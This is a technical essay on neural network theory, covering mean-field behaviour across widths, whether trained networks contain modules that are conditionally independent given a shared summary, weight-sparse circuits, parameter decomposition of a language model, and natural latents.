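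In that task, the target was the sum of a linear and a cubic function of the input's position along a hidden direction. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel trained 200 networks by gradient descent with added noise, each with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. They pooled all 140,000 neurons and plotted the distribution of their alignment with the hidden direction. Before the transition, the distribution followed the predicted curve closely, even for rare alignments, and the fit improved as they scaled up the network and the data together. After the transition, a second group of neurons appeared near full alignment, as predicted. The fit was worst close to the transition, which they attribute to the finite size of the networks.

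The pooled histogram is good evidence for the distribution of a single neuron, but it doesn't show how the aligned neurons are spread among the networks. Suppose each network has two aligned neurons on average. With independent draws, about 13.5% of the networks would have none and would miss the cubic part of the target. If the neurons respond to one another through the shared error, nearly every network might have at least one. Both cases could produce the same pooled histogram. Counting the aligned neurons in each of the 200 networks would distinguish them.

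Another of their experiments shows why width alone doesn't put a network in the mean-field regime. They trained networks of 700, 1,400 and 2,800 neurons on 600 examples, without reducing the noise as the width increased. The narrowest networks developed aligned neurons and showed the delayed improvement on test data typical of grokking. The widest did not develop aligned neurons, because widening a network in this way moves it towards the kernel regime.

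### Do networks of different widths learn the same thing?

If neurons are draws from a distribution that has settled to its infinite-width form, a wider network just contains more draws. Networks of different widths should then have nearly the same outputs, kernels and spread of activations. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) tested this on image classifiers and on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It used the maximal update parameterisation, or $\mu$P, a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to the width. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), $\mu$P is equivalent to mean-field scaling at sufficient numerical precision.

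The width at which networks began to behave alike depended on the difficulty of the task. It was about 128 for a single pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and about 512 for four passes through ImageNet. For transformers making one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it was about 4,000. Large language models reach such widths; GPT-3, for example, had a width of 12,288.

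Networks of different widths agreed on more than average loss. They gave similar scores to the same test images and hidden words, and had similar kernels and attention patterns. In the image networks, the distribution of preactivations across neurons started Gaussian and became clearly non-Gaussian during training, but its shape was the same at every large width. In the transformers, the distribution stayed close to Gaussian, though its mean and variance changed. These comparisons give concrete numbers, whereas the theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni guarantees agreement only at some polynomial width.

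Neurons can be strongly dependent even when networks of different widths behave consistently. Replacing each neuron in a two-layer network of 128 neurons with four exact copies, under mean-field scaling, gives a network of 512 neurons with the same output, kernel and distribution of preactivations. But the new neurons come in identical groups of four, so each one determines three others. Nobody expects training to produce such groups, but none of the measurements would reveal them.

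### How narrow networks fall behind

The agreement weakened as training continued. On ImageNet and in the language tasks, narrower networks gradually fell behind wider ones, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept pace with the widest. The sampling noise that comes from a narrow network having fewer draws does not fully explain this gap. When Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks that differed only in their starting weights, the averages still performed worse than one wide network.

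For two-layer networks with mean-field scaling, averaging the outputs of eight networks of 128 neurons gives exactly the output of a 1,024-neuron network whose neurons come from eight separate runs. If the neurons in narrow and wide networks followed the same distribution, a large enough average would match the infinitely wide network. The deep networks in the experiment don't combine exactly this way, but the result suggests that a narrow network learns a different distribution. Vyas and colleagues found that narrowness barely changed the kernels' eigenvalues but shifted more of the target into directions that the kernel learns slowly.

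They also found that the formula $CN^{-\beta}+D$ fitted the late training loss very well, but the exponent $\beta$ varied between tasks and differed markedly from 1, the value expected from small corrections to the mean-field limit. The estimate that two neurons have a covariance of order $1/N$ comes from the same kind of expansion, so it may also be unreliable late in training on hard tasks.

Networks of different widths also behaved differently when they were trained repeatedly on the same data. With a set of 200,000 images, the differences never disappeared on the training examples, although they nearly did on test images. When half of the labels in a smaller set were wrong, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results apply when training time stays fixed as width grows. They make no claim about increasing both together, which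 is how developers usually scale up language models.

Later papers qualify this. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) gives the distance from the infinite-width limit under $\mu$P as order $1/\sqrt N$, which is about 4% at width 512 and 1.6% at width 4,000 before allowing for an unknown constant. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* notes that deviations from the limit build up after only a few training steps, particularly with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. Some properties still stabilise at widths small enough to be useful. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under $\mu$P* (2025) discusses one of these, the best learning rate, which engineers can tune on a small model and reuse on a large one.

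### Comparing tasks, widths and training methods

| Experiment | Task | Width | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Greenspan: separate retraining | Target with two inputs | 2,048 replacement neurons | Unlimited data | Same cloud, similar loss |
| Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel: pooled neurons | Cubic target, 150 inputs | 700, then scaled up and down | Gradient descent with noise | Predicted distribution fits, less well near the transition |
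| Guth and colleagues: resampled layers | CIFAR-10 | Best at the largest width | Stochastic gradient descent | 85% or 89% accuracy, against 92% |
| Vyas and colleagues: different widths | ImageNet, Wikitext-103 | About 512 and 4,000 | One to four passes through the data | Alike early, narrower networks worse later |

Only the retraining and resampling experiments replace whole layers with independent neurons, so they are the most direct tests. Retraining gave the cleaner match, but on a much easier problem. The transformer results test only consistency, so a resampling experiment on a transformer would be far more informative.

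The activation function probably matters more to the outcome than the training method. Noisy gradient descent produced both the predicted distribution on the cubic task and the sparse parity network in which 9 of 512 neurons stood out, so the training method doesn't explain the difference. The toy network and the cubic task used bounded activations, whereas the parity network used ReLU. The modular addition theory uses squared activations, which are also unbounded, but its additional penalty takes the place of a bound by stopping the formula for $\Phi$ from favouring ever larger weights. Scattering networks are an exception, since their activations are unbounded too, though each layer rescales them to a standard size.

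The two ImageNet results seem to conflict. Vyas and colleagues found nearly consistent behaviour at a width of about 512, while the last layers of Guth and colleagues' ResNet-18 had not converged. Differences in set-up could explain this. Guth and colleagues used the standard parameterisation and did not adjust the learning rate for width, so their wider networks may have been approaching a different limit. They also compared the activations of individual layers, which can differ even when two networks produce similar outputs.

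Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a network of finite width is in the mean-field regime or the kernel regime. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* supports them on one point: with suitable constants, the standard parameterisation and $\mu$P agree exactly at any single width, and they differ only in what happens as the width changes. Vaintrob and Greenspan prefer to ask about particular mechanisms inside a network, because some may resemble one limit and some the other. One function of a network could then depend on many interchangeable neurons while another depends on a few specialised neurons in the same layer.

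## Do trained networks contain modules that are independent given a summary?

If all the neurons in a layer are independent given the shared summary, then any way of dividing them into groups produces independent groups. Such a layer has no modules, because no division is better than any other. In a modular layer, different groups are independent given the summary, but neurons within the same group are still dependent on one another.

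The total correlation makes this exact. Divide a layer $X$ into groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$. Given a summary $S$,

$$\mathrm{TC}(X\mid S)=\sum_{k}\mathrm{TC}(G_k\mid S)+\Big[\sum_k H(G_k\mid S)-H(X\mid S)\Big]$$

The sum measures dependence inside the groups, and the bracket measures dependence between them. Both are zero if the neurons are independent. If the groups are modules, the sum is large and the bracket is close to zero.

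Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons contains two 500-neuron copies of the four-bit XOR circuit, one reading bits 1 to 4 and the other reading bits 5 to 8. In every training run, each copy settles on one of its three pairings independently of the other. With no summary, the total correlation is about 791 bits inside each copy and zero between them, so the layer has two modules. But if the summary includes both pairings, all the neurons become independent and the modules disappear. Whether a network has modules therefore depends on how detailed the summary is. To reveal modules, the summary has to contain what the groups share and leave out each group's internal state.

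If weight decay also keeps the total size of the weights nearly fixed, one copy has smaller weights whenever the other has larger ones. Knowing how the total divides between the copies removes this dependence without revealing either pairing, so the copies are modules that are independent given a summary.

### Three definitions of a module

Most work on neural networks defines modules by connectivity. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) measures the isolation of a group as $W_{\text{int}}/(W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}})$, where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the total strength of the connections inside the group and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the strength of those that leave it.

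A functional definition is based on what goes wrong when a group is missing. Neurologists look for a double dissociation, where damage to one region impairs one ability but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse.

Some theoretical neuroscientists define a module as a factor of a probability distribution. They use a mean-field approximation, which treats the distribution over a system's states, given its sensory input, as a product of one factor per module. In their simulation of 17 coupled components, changing one input moved the components near it but not those near a different input, and the central components responded to both inputs. The simulation used the factorised equations, so it illustrates the definition but doesn't test whether a real brain fits it.

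Factorisation is the definition closest to conditional independence. But anyone can write a product for any system, so what matters is how closely the product approximates the true distribution. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, the best product differs from the true distribution by about 1.2 bits, which is their mutual information.

These definitions can give different results. The same-input toy network has dependent activations but no connection, while the wired toy network has a connection but independent activations.

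### Many small circuits with a common budget

Vaintrob conjectures that a large network splits into many small circuits, each simple enough that the network's width is effectively infinite for it. The circuits would affect one another through shared resources, such as the total weight norm (the overall size of the weights), and through hierarchical relationships, but would otherwise be independent.

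Sharing a limited resource can couple circuits. As a toy example, suppose that a circuit with squared weight norm $n$ has a loss of $1/n$, and that all the circuits share a total norm budget of 100. A single circuit would use the whole budget, and at the margin its loss would fall by only about 0.0001 per extra unit. With 50 circuits, each gets 2 units, and the marginal reduction is 0.25 per unit, which is 2,500 times as large. A circuit trained alone with a weight-decay penalty of $0.25\,n$ would also settle at 2 units. Each of the 50 circuits therefore behaves as if it were alone but under much stronger regularisation, meaning pressure towards small weights. Vaintrob calls this emergent regularisation and expects it to put some small circuits in the mean-field regime even when the network's scaling would otherwise favour the kernel regime.

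The shared summary here is the marginal value of weight norm. Given this value, we can work out each circuit separately, as in the cavity method. Adding a 51st circuit raises the marginal value only from 0.25 to 0.26. But a network has far fewer circuits than neurons, so the dependence left between circuits is larger than that between neurons. If 50 interchangeable circuits share a fixed total, the correlation between the norms of any two is about $-0.02$, compared with $-0.001$ for 1,000 neurons.

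Vaintrob expects exceptions, such as circuits that rely on specialised neurons and systems that mix mean-field and kernel behaviour too closely for separate analysis.

### The sparse denoising network

The conjecture's best-developed example is a network that removes noise from a sparse list of numbers. Each input has $d$ entries, two or three of which are 1 and the rest 0, plus a little Gaussian noise. Each entry counts as a feature, so if the network's one hidden layer has fewer than $d$ neurons, the network must use superposition, which means representing more features than it has neurons.

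Vaintrob and collaborators used the activation function $\tanh^3$, which suppresses weak signals. An input of 1.5 gives an activation of 0.74, and an input of 0.1 gives 0.001. Each neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight for every feature, and these pairs of weights are the theory's components. To first order, the theory treats the pairs as independent draws from one distribution, given a few collective quantities.

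When the hidden layer has more neurons than there are features, the trained weights take only five values, apart from numerical error, and each neuron handles at most one feature. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, the incoming weights instead cluster around 0, 1.5 and $-1.5$. The pattern of non-zero weights looks random.

This randomness creates a shared term and a separate disturbance for each feature. Suppose one weight in twenty is non-zero, chosen independently. Each feature then uses about 51 neurons, and two features share about 2.6 neurons, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The average overlap is the same for every feature, so one number can describe it. The deviations differ from pair to pair, stay fixed after training, and push each weight slightly away from the centre of its cluster. Physicists call such fixed deviations frozen noise, or quenched disorder.

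A better arrangement can't remove all of the interference. If we represent each feature by a direction of unit length in the hidden layer, any two features would ideally be at right angles. For $d$ directions in $h$ dimensions, with $d$ larger than $h$, the average squared overlap between two directions is at least

$$\frac{d/h-1}{d-1}$$

With these numbers the minimum is about 0.00065, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.026. Once the average is at its minimum, making one pair of features closer to perpendicular makes other pairs overlap more. As in the spin glass, this frustration leaves a huge number of almost equally good arrangements.

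A summary that recorded the whole arrangement would need about three million entries, each recording whether one weight is zero. The theory avoids this by treating the arrangement as random noise, so it needs only the fraction of non-zero weights and the strength of the noise. That works only if the arrangement has no important hidden pattern. The theory predicts Gaussian scatter within each cluster. The central cluster looks roughly Gaussian, but the outer two appear to have more structure. The evidence so far consists of plots of trained networks' weights and doesn't include a measurement of how dependent the components are.

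The first-order independence did not hold in a variant with a more common activation function (GELU) and a different loss. Some pairs of weights were coupled to a pair in another cluster, so the theory has to treat the two pairs as one component. Such a component is a very small module whose members depend on each other but perhaps not on the rest of the network.

### Clusters in the weights

Researchers first looked for modules in the weights alone. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) describes how Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of weights as connection strengths. They divided the graph into groups with an algorithm called spectral clustering, computed the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group, and added these shares to get the cut. As a baseline, they computed the cut for copies of the network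 with shuffled weights. They found that image networks trained on ImageNet were more clustered than their shuffled copies. Pruning, which removes most of the weights, increased the difference in simple fully connected networks but not in small convolutional ones.

Zhang repeated the measurement on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. The gap between the shuffled cut and the real cut was 0.27 in the original network, 0.54 after removing 70% of the weights and 1.03 after removing 90%. Most of the increase came from the positions of the removed weights. When Zhang kept those positions fixed and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap in the 70% network fell to 0.33.

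To test whether the network's computation had also become more modular, Zhang looked for class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that can still decide whether an image belongs to one class when every other node is frozen at its average activation. In the original network, the circuits for 100 classes contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes on average. Among circuits that reproduced their networks' decisions equally well, those in the pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Pruned circuits also overlapped at least as much as the original ones.

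In the original network, 2.66% of the nodes, or nearly 2,000, appeared in at least 90% of the class circuits, about 14 times as many as random circuits of the same sizes would share. The classes therefore do not have separate modules, although they could have separate parts attached to a common core. Zhang's comparison measures only overlap, so it doesn't show whether the core works as a shared summary. One could test this by holding the core's activations fixed and measuring how much dependence remains between the other nodes of different circuits.

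Networks can also be trained to form separate groups. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, on a memory task while penalising the mutual information between two groups of neurons. An index of how cleanly the correlations separate the groups averaged 0.299 over 20 trials, compared with $-0.016$ without the penalty. The groups became less dependent across inputs, without conditioning on a summary, but only because the training penalised their dependence.

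### Switching groups of neurons off

Hod and colleagues moved from connections to function by testing whether groups of neurons serve recognisable subtasks. Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) continued this work in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*. They used a method from the study of social and other networks to group neurons with similar patterns of connections, then set the output of whole groups to zero.

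In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, switching off one group in the first layer lowered accuracy on the digit 3 by about 33 percentage points, but on 1 and 2 by less than 6. A second network distinguished cats from dogs with an accuracy of 98.7%. Switching off one group in its second layer reduced this to 94.2%, and switching off another reduced it to 98.1%. Switching off both reduced it to 69.9%, a loss of 28.8 points, compared with 5.1 for the two separate losses added together.

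Lan and colleagues interpret this as complementary information in the two groups, but independent contributions could produce the same numbers. Suppose the network answers "cat" whenever the total evidence is positive. Two groups contribute 2 units each, and the rest of the network contributes $-1$ in total. The total is 3 with both groups, 1 with either one missing and $-1$ with both missing. The answer changes only when both groups are missing, even though their contributions simply add. To tell whether groups interact, an experimenter needs a finer measure than accuracy, such as the log-odds of the answer. Showing that these groups are special would also require turning off random groups of the same sizes for comparison.

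The independent parts of a network may be directions in a layer's activity rather than groups of neurons. For example, let $u$ and $v$ be independent coin tosses with values $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose one neuron's activation is $u+v$ and another's is $u-v$. Exactly one of the two activations is always zero, so the neurons share one bit of information even though their correlation is zero. The directions $u$ and $v$ are still independent, but testing individual neurons would not reveal them.

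In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found a similar pattern in recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks borrowed from cognitive experiments. The tasks included responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for a part of the network's activity that was sufficient for each task, removed it, and measured the damage to both tasks. Their index is higher when each removal mainly harms the task that the removed activity was sufficient for.

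| How the activity is divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a more general linear change of coordinates | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The networks differ in their activation functions. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, while tanh is S-shaped. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08, so the problem was using neurons as the parts. However, each step down the table also gives the search more freedom. Saha and colleagues removed the parts during the tasks, which gave causal evidence that two tasks can use separate directions. This doesn't show that activity along those directions is independent given a summary.

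### Circuits in networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

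One circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. Two neurons in an early layer detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 32 of which the circuit doesn't use.

Freezing the other nodes at their averages is a direct causal test of the mean-field idea. If the circuit still works, it needs only constant average values from the rest of the network on this task. Deleting the circuit while leaving everything else intact severely harmed performance, so the circuit was also necessary. But because the averages are the same for every input, freezing would also remove the variation in a shared summary that differed from one text to another. The search would then have to include the nodes carrying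 that summary in the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict how the full network would fail. The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the signal. The full network did make mistakes on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that studying the circuit separately revealed something about the whole network.

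These tests compare one circuit with the rest of the network. To identify a set of modules, we would also need to know how the circuits for different tasks affect one another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many weights in such models have an understandable role, but notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits. Sparse training is also inefficient, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

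### Dividing the weights of a language model

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights of an ordinary trained network. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They expressed each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent reads activity along one direction and writes along another. Subcomponents can spread over many neurons or attention heads, so this method can find parts like the rotated directions in the coin example.

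The method provides 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 end up in use. The model needs about 205 of them at any one position in a text. A second network estimates which ones, and training then checks whether the model's output stays the same when any combination of the others is removed, fully or partly.

Removing all the seemingly unnecessary subcomponents at once isn't enough to show that they are unnecessary, because their effects can cancel. If two subcomponents add 5 and $-5$ to an output, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work by Csordás and colleagues, who learned a mask for each subtask that keeps the weights the subtask needs and deletes the others. If the masks for two subtasks overlap little, the network seems modular. But learning a mask tests only one combination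 of deletions, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that such masks would still work if the combination were chosen deliberately to make them fail.

The strict requirement is a form of causal independence. Let $S_1$ be the subcomponents that the model needs for text $x_1$, and $S_2$ those that it needs for a different text. Then the output should satisfy

$$f(x_1\mid S_1)\approx f(x_1\mid S_1\cup S_2)$$

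so switching on the machinery for the second text doesn't disturb the processing of the first. If this holds in general, explanations of single texts can be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

The model passes this test for typical combinations. Removing unnecessary subcomponents at random raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level that the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. It fails for the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for harmful removals and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

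| Steps of search | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Small remainders adding up could explain part of this. Suppose 9,800 unused subcomponents each shift some output by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, half upwards and half downwards. Removing a random half typically changes the output by about $50\varepsilon$, because most of the shifts cancel. Removing only the upward ones changes it by $4{,}900\varepsilon$. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a search can exploit random interference in unused circuitry, so they don't think a good decomposition has to survive every possible removal, though they expect that better methods could produce decompositions that survive many more.

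One example from Bushnaq and colleagues lets us check whether the effects of two subcomponents add up in log-odds. After an opening angle bracket, the model gave the matching closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. If the effects added up exactly in log-odds, removing both would give 0.048. The two subcomponents therefore acted almost additively here, although Bushnaq and colleagues traced a path that partly connects the subcomponents' layers. This is a single prompt, but the same calculation would work for any pair.

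### Blocks and stripes

Bushnaq and colleagues also estimated how much subcomponents can interact inside a layer. Their measure is high when two subcomponents write to the same neurons and are active on the same text. They then grouped subcomponents that the model tends to need at the same time, and arranged the interaction strengths in a table with group members next to each other.

Many of the strong interactions were within groups, forming blocks along the table's diagonal. Most of the others formed stripes across the whole table, because a few subcomponents interact with nearly everything. This is roughly what modules with a shared summary would look like. The blocks would be the modules, and the widely interacting subcomponents would carry the summary. The second layer was an exception, with so many interactions that Bushnaq and colleagues suspect its decomposition is flawed.

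They describe the measure as crude and the investigation as very preliminary. Two subcomponents can write to the same neurons without affecting each other's contribution to the output. The grouping also uses joint activity, which is half of what the measure records, so some block structure would appear automatically. Comparing the groups with random groups of the same sizes, and testing them on texts that weren't used to choose them, would show how much of the block structure arises this way.

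They also give a theoretical reason to expect blocks. If a layer contains both a circuit that recalls where the Eiffel Tower is and one that adds months of the year, interactions between the two would cause errors, so training should discourage those interactions. This argument is limited because superposition can make some interference unavoidable, as the sparse denoising network shows.

The decomposition may also miss redundant parts, which matters because mean-field theory relies on redundancy. If two mechanisms do the same thing, a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set may keep only one and leave the other in the remainder. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looked for subcomponents whose removal damages the extracted circuit but hardly affects the full model, which suggests that the full model has a backup. It found many in a toy model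 built to contain redundancy. In parts of a language model, it found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms for one type of computer code and no such signs for another.

### Which results concern conditional independence?

| Work | What it measured | Result and comparison | What it held fixed | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Clustering of weights | 1.03 after heavy pruning, 0.27 before | Nothing | Clustering only |
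| Lan and colleagues | Accuracy without two groups | 69.9%, against 98.7% for the intact network | Nothing | Groups that matter to the output |
| Saha and colleagues | Selective damage in tanh networks | 0.47 by direction, 0.00 by neuron | Nothing | Causal separation of two tasks |
| *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures* | Separation of correlations | 0.299 with the penalty, $-0.016$ without | Nothing | Weaker dependence across inputs |
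| Gao and colleagues | Size of circuits | 16 times fewer connections than in ordinary models | All other nodes, at their averages | Causal independence from the rest |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Effect of removing unneeded parts | Divergence of 0.83 after a short search, 40.2 after a long one | Nothing | Partial causal independence |

None of these experiments conditions on a summary that varies between inputs or between training runs, so none directly tests whether modules are conditionally independent. The last two come closest, because they test whether one part keeps working when others change.

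The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would be good for a direct test. The subcomponents that form the stripes are natural candidates for the summary. Two of the most active subcomponents in the model's second attention layer together direct attention to recent words, and the model needs each of them at more than 96% of positions. An experimenter could fix the activations of the most widely interacting subcomponents and measure how well one block's activity predicts another's. If the blocks are modules, that prediction should become much weaker, while subcomponents in the same block should still predict one another. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen subcomponents would give a baseline.

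The activity of two subcomponents can be dependent because of the texts used, even if neither subcomponent affects the other. For example, subcomponents for closing brackets and for naming variables are both active in computer code and mostly inactive in novels. To account for this, the summary would also need to record what kind of text the model is reading, and the stripe subcomponents may not carry that information.

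## Is the shared summary a natural abstraction?

A few sentences from almost anywhere in a text reveal what kind of text it is, which is useful for both people and language models to track. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposes in his natural abstraction hypothesis that most human concepts are similar. Each concept summarizes part of the world with the small amount of information that is relevant far away from that part, and a wide range of minds arrive at approximately the same concepts.

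If a network's shared summary were a natural abstraction, researchers studying the network with different methods should find the same summary. Conditional independence alone doesn't ensure this. A layer's neurons are independent given the layer's full input, and the average pair can be nearly independent given the values of a hundred randomly chosen neurons, but these two summaries may have little in common.

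### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) adds a second condition, redundancy, to conditional independence, which it calls mediation. A variable mediates between parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ if the parts are independent given the variable, and it is redundant if each part alone determines it. For example, small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle all reveal the bicycle's colour, so the colour is redundant over the patches.

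A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk with enough molecules reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent.

Their central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Suppose $S$ mediates between two parts with an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, meaning that $I(X_1;X_2\mid S)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$. Suppose also that each part determines $R$ up to an uncertainty of $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, so $H(R\mid X_1)$ and $H(R\mid X_2)$ are both at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$. Then

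$$H(R\mid S)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter algebraic proof. One way to do the algebra is to split the uncertainty about $R$ into two terms:

$$H(R\mid S)=H(R\mid S,X_1)+I(R;X_1\mid S)$$

The first term is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ because $X_1$ nearly determines $R$. The second is the information that $X_1$ carries about $R$ given $S$. Since $X_2$ also nearly determines $R$, $X_1$ can carry at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ more information about $R$ than about $X_2$ given $S$, and it carries at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ about $X_2$.

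Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The side that came up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem therefore implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side. The majority side is not a mediator, because even when it is known to be heads, 900 heads in one batch still predicts about 900 heads in the other.

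### Translating between two observers

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which mediates between the two parts. If Alice's variable is also redundant, the theorem implies that Bob's variable determines it, so in principle she can translate her concept into his terms without knowing in advance how he thinks.

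No weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden variable, because the two parts are trivially independent given either one. If Alice can recover a variable from every hidden variable Bob might choose, she must be able to recover it from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both observers use natural latents, each observer's variable determines the other's.

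The theorem applies only to hidden variables that mediate between the same two parts. It guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell note that the observers would still have to find it.

### The magnet in spins and in blocks

A mean-field summary is a mediator by construction, so we only need to check whether it is redundant. In the magnet at coupling 1.5, a spin agrees with the sign of the magnetisation about 93% of the time. Observing one spin therefore reduces the uncertainty about the sign from one bit to about 0.37 bits. Observing ten spins reduces it to about 0.0005 bits, and observing a block of 100 reduces it to less than $10^{-20}$ bits.

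The table gives both errors for a magnet of 1,000 spins. The field $h$ is continuous and no finite block can determine it exactly, so in its case the last column gives the information about $h$ that the other part would add.

| Parts | Summary | Dependence left between the parts (bits) | Uncertainty left by one part (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spins | Sign | 0.0000003 | 0.37 |
| Two blocks of 100 | Sign | 0.003 | Below $10^{-20}$ |
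| Two halves | Sign | 0.045 | Practically 0 |
| Two halves | Field $h$ | 0 | 0.16 |

So the sign is a very good natural latent over blocks of 100 spins. If another physicist describes the magnet with a summary that leaves at most 0.01 bits of dependence between two such blocks, that summary must leave no more than about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the sign. The theorem guarantees much less over single spins, because even a summary that leaves no dependence between them could leave up to 0.74 bits of uncertainty about the sign.

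*Calculating natural latents via resampling* describes a weaker form of redundancy that earlier versions of the theory used. It requires only that the variable can be recovered from all the parts but one. The sign meets this condition even when each part is a single spin, because it can be recovered almost perfectly from the other 999 spins.

The field makes the spins exactly independent but is harder to estimate from them. Within one sign, it varies around 1.29 with a standard deviation of 0.050. Inspecting a block of 100 spins reduces that standard deviation only to 0.048, and inspecting all 1,000 reduces it to 0.039. A block therefore reveals the field's approximate value, mainly through its sign, but gives almost no information about the small deviations.

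### Why exact natural latents are rare

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) uses results from the 1970s to explain why the two conditions conflict. Gács and Körner asked how much information two observers can each extract from their own data while being certain to get the same result. Wyner asked how little information a variable can contain and still make the two sets of data independent once it is known. An exact natural latent exists only if both amounts equal the mutual information.

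With a little noise, two variables can have high mutual information but no shared information that can be extracted from each with certainty. Suppose Alice sees a fair bit and Bob sees a copy, except that 1% of the time an unrelated fair bit replaces the copy. They still share 0.955 bits of mutual information. But each of Alice's values is now compatible with each of Bob's, so they are sure to agree only if they both give the same fixed answer whatever they see. Strictly speaking, the sign of a finite magnet can't be extracted with certainty from separate parts of it either, because every arrangement of the spins has some probability.

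*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives an identity that links the two kinds of error for any variable $S$:

$$I(S;X_2\mid X_1)+I(S;X_1\mid X_2)=I(S;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)+I(X_1;X_2\mid S)$$

The left side is the information about $S$ that each part would add to the other. If $S$ is an exact mediator, the last term on the right is zero, so the left side is zero only if $S$ carries no more information about the parts than they share with each other. For two Gaussian parts with correlation $\rho$ and any exact mediator $S$, the information about $S$ that each part adds to the other, averaged over the two parts, is at least $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits. This bound approaches half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1.

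For a given sign, the two halves of the magnet are approximately Gaussian, with a correlation of about 0.25. The formula then gives 0.16 bits, which matches the field's value in the table, so no other exact mediator would be easier to read from the halves.

A compromise between the two conditions helps only partly, because the larger of the two errors can't fall below about 0.21 bits as the correlation of two Gaussian parts approaches 1. The difficulty also arises when the parts are two batches of die rolls, over which Wentworth and Lorell treat the die's bias as an approximate natural latent. A second batch of equal length halves the variance of any estimate of the bias, which adds about half a bit of information about it, however long the batches are.

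Psychologists know a version of this problem from factor analysis, which explains correlated test scores by a hidden factor. Given that factor, the scores are independent. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats the factor model as a minimal neural network and studies why the data don't determine the factor. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, one test accounts for half of the factor's variance and ten tests account for 91%.

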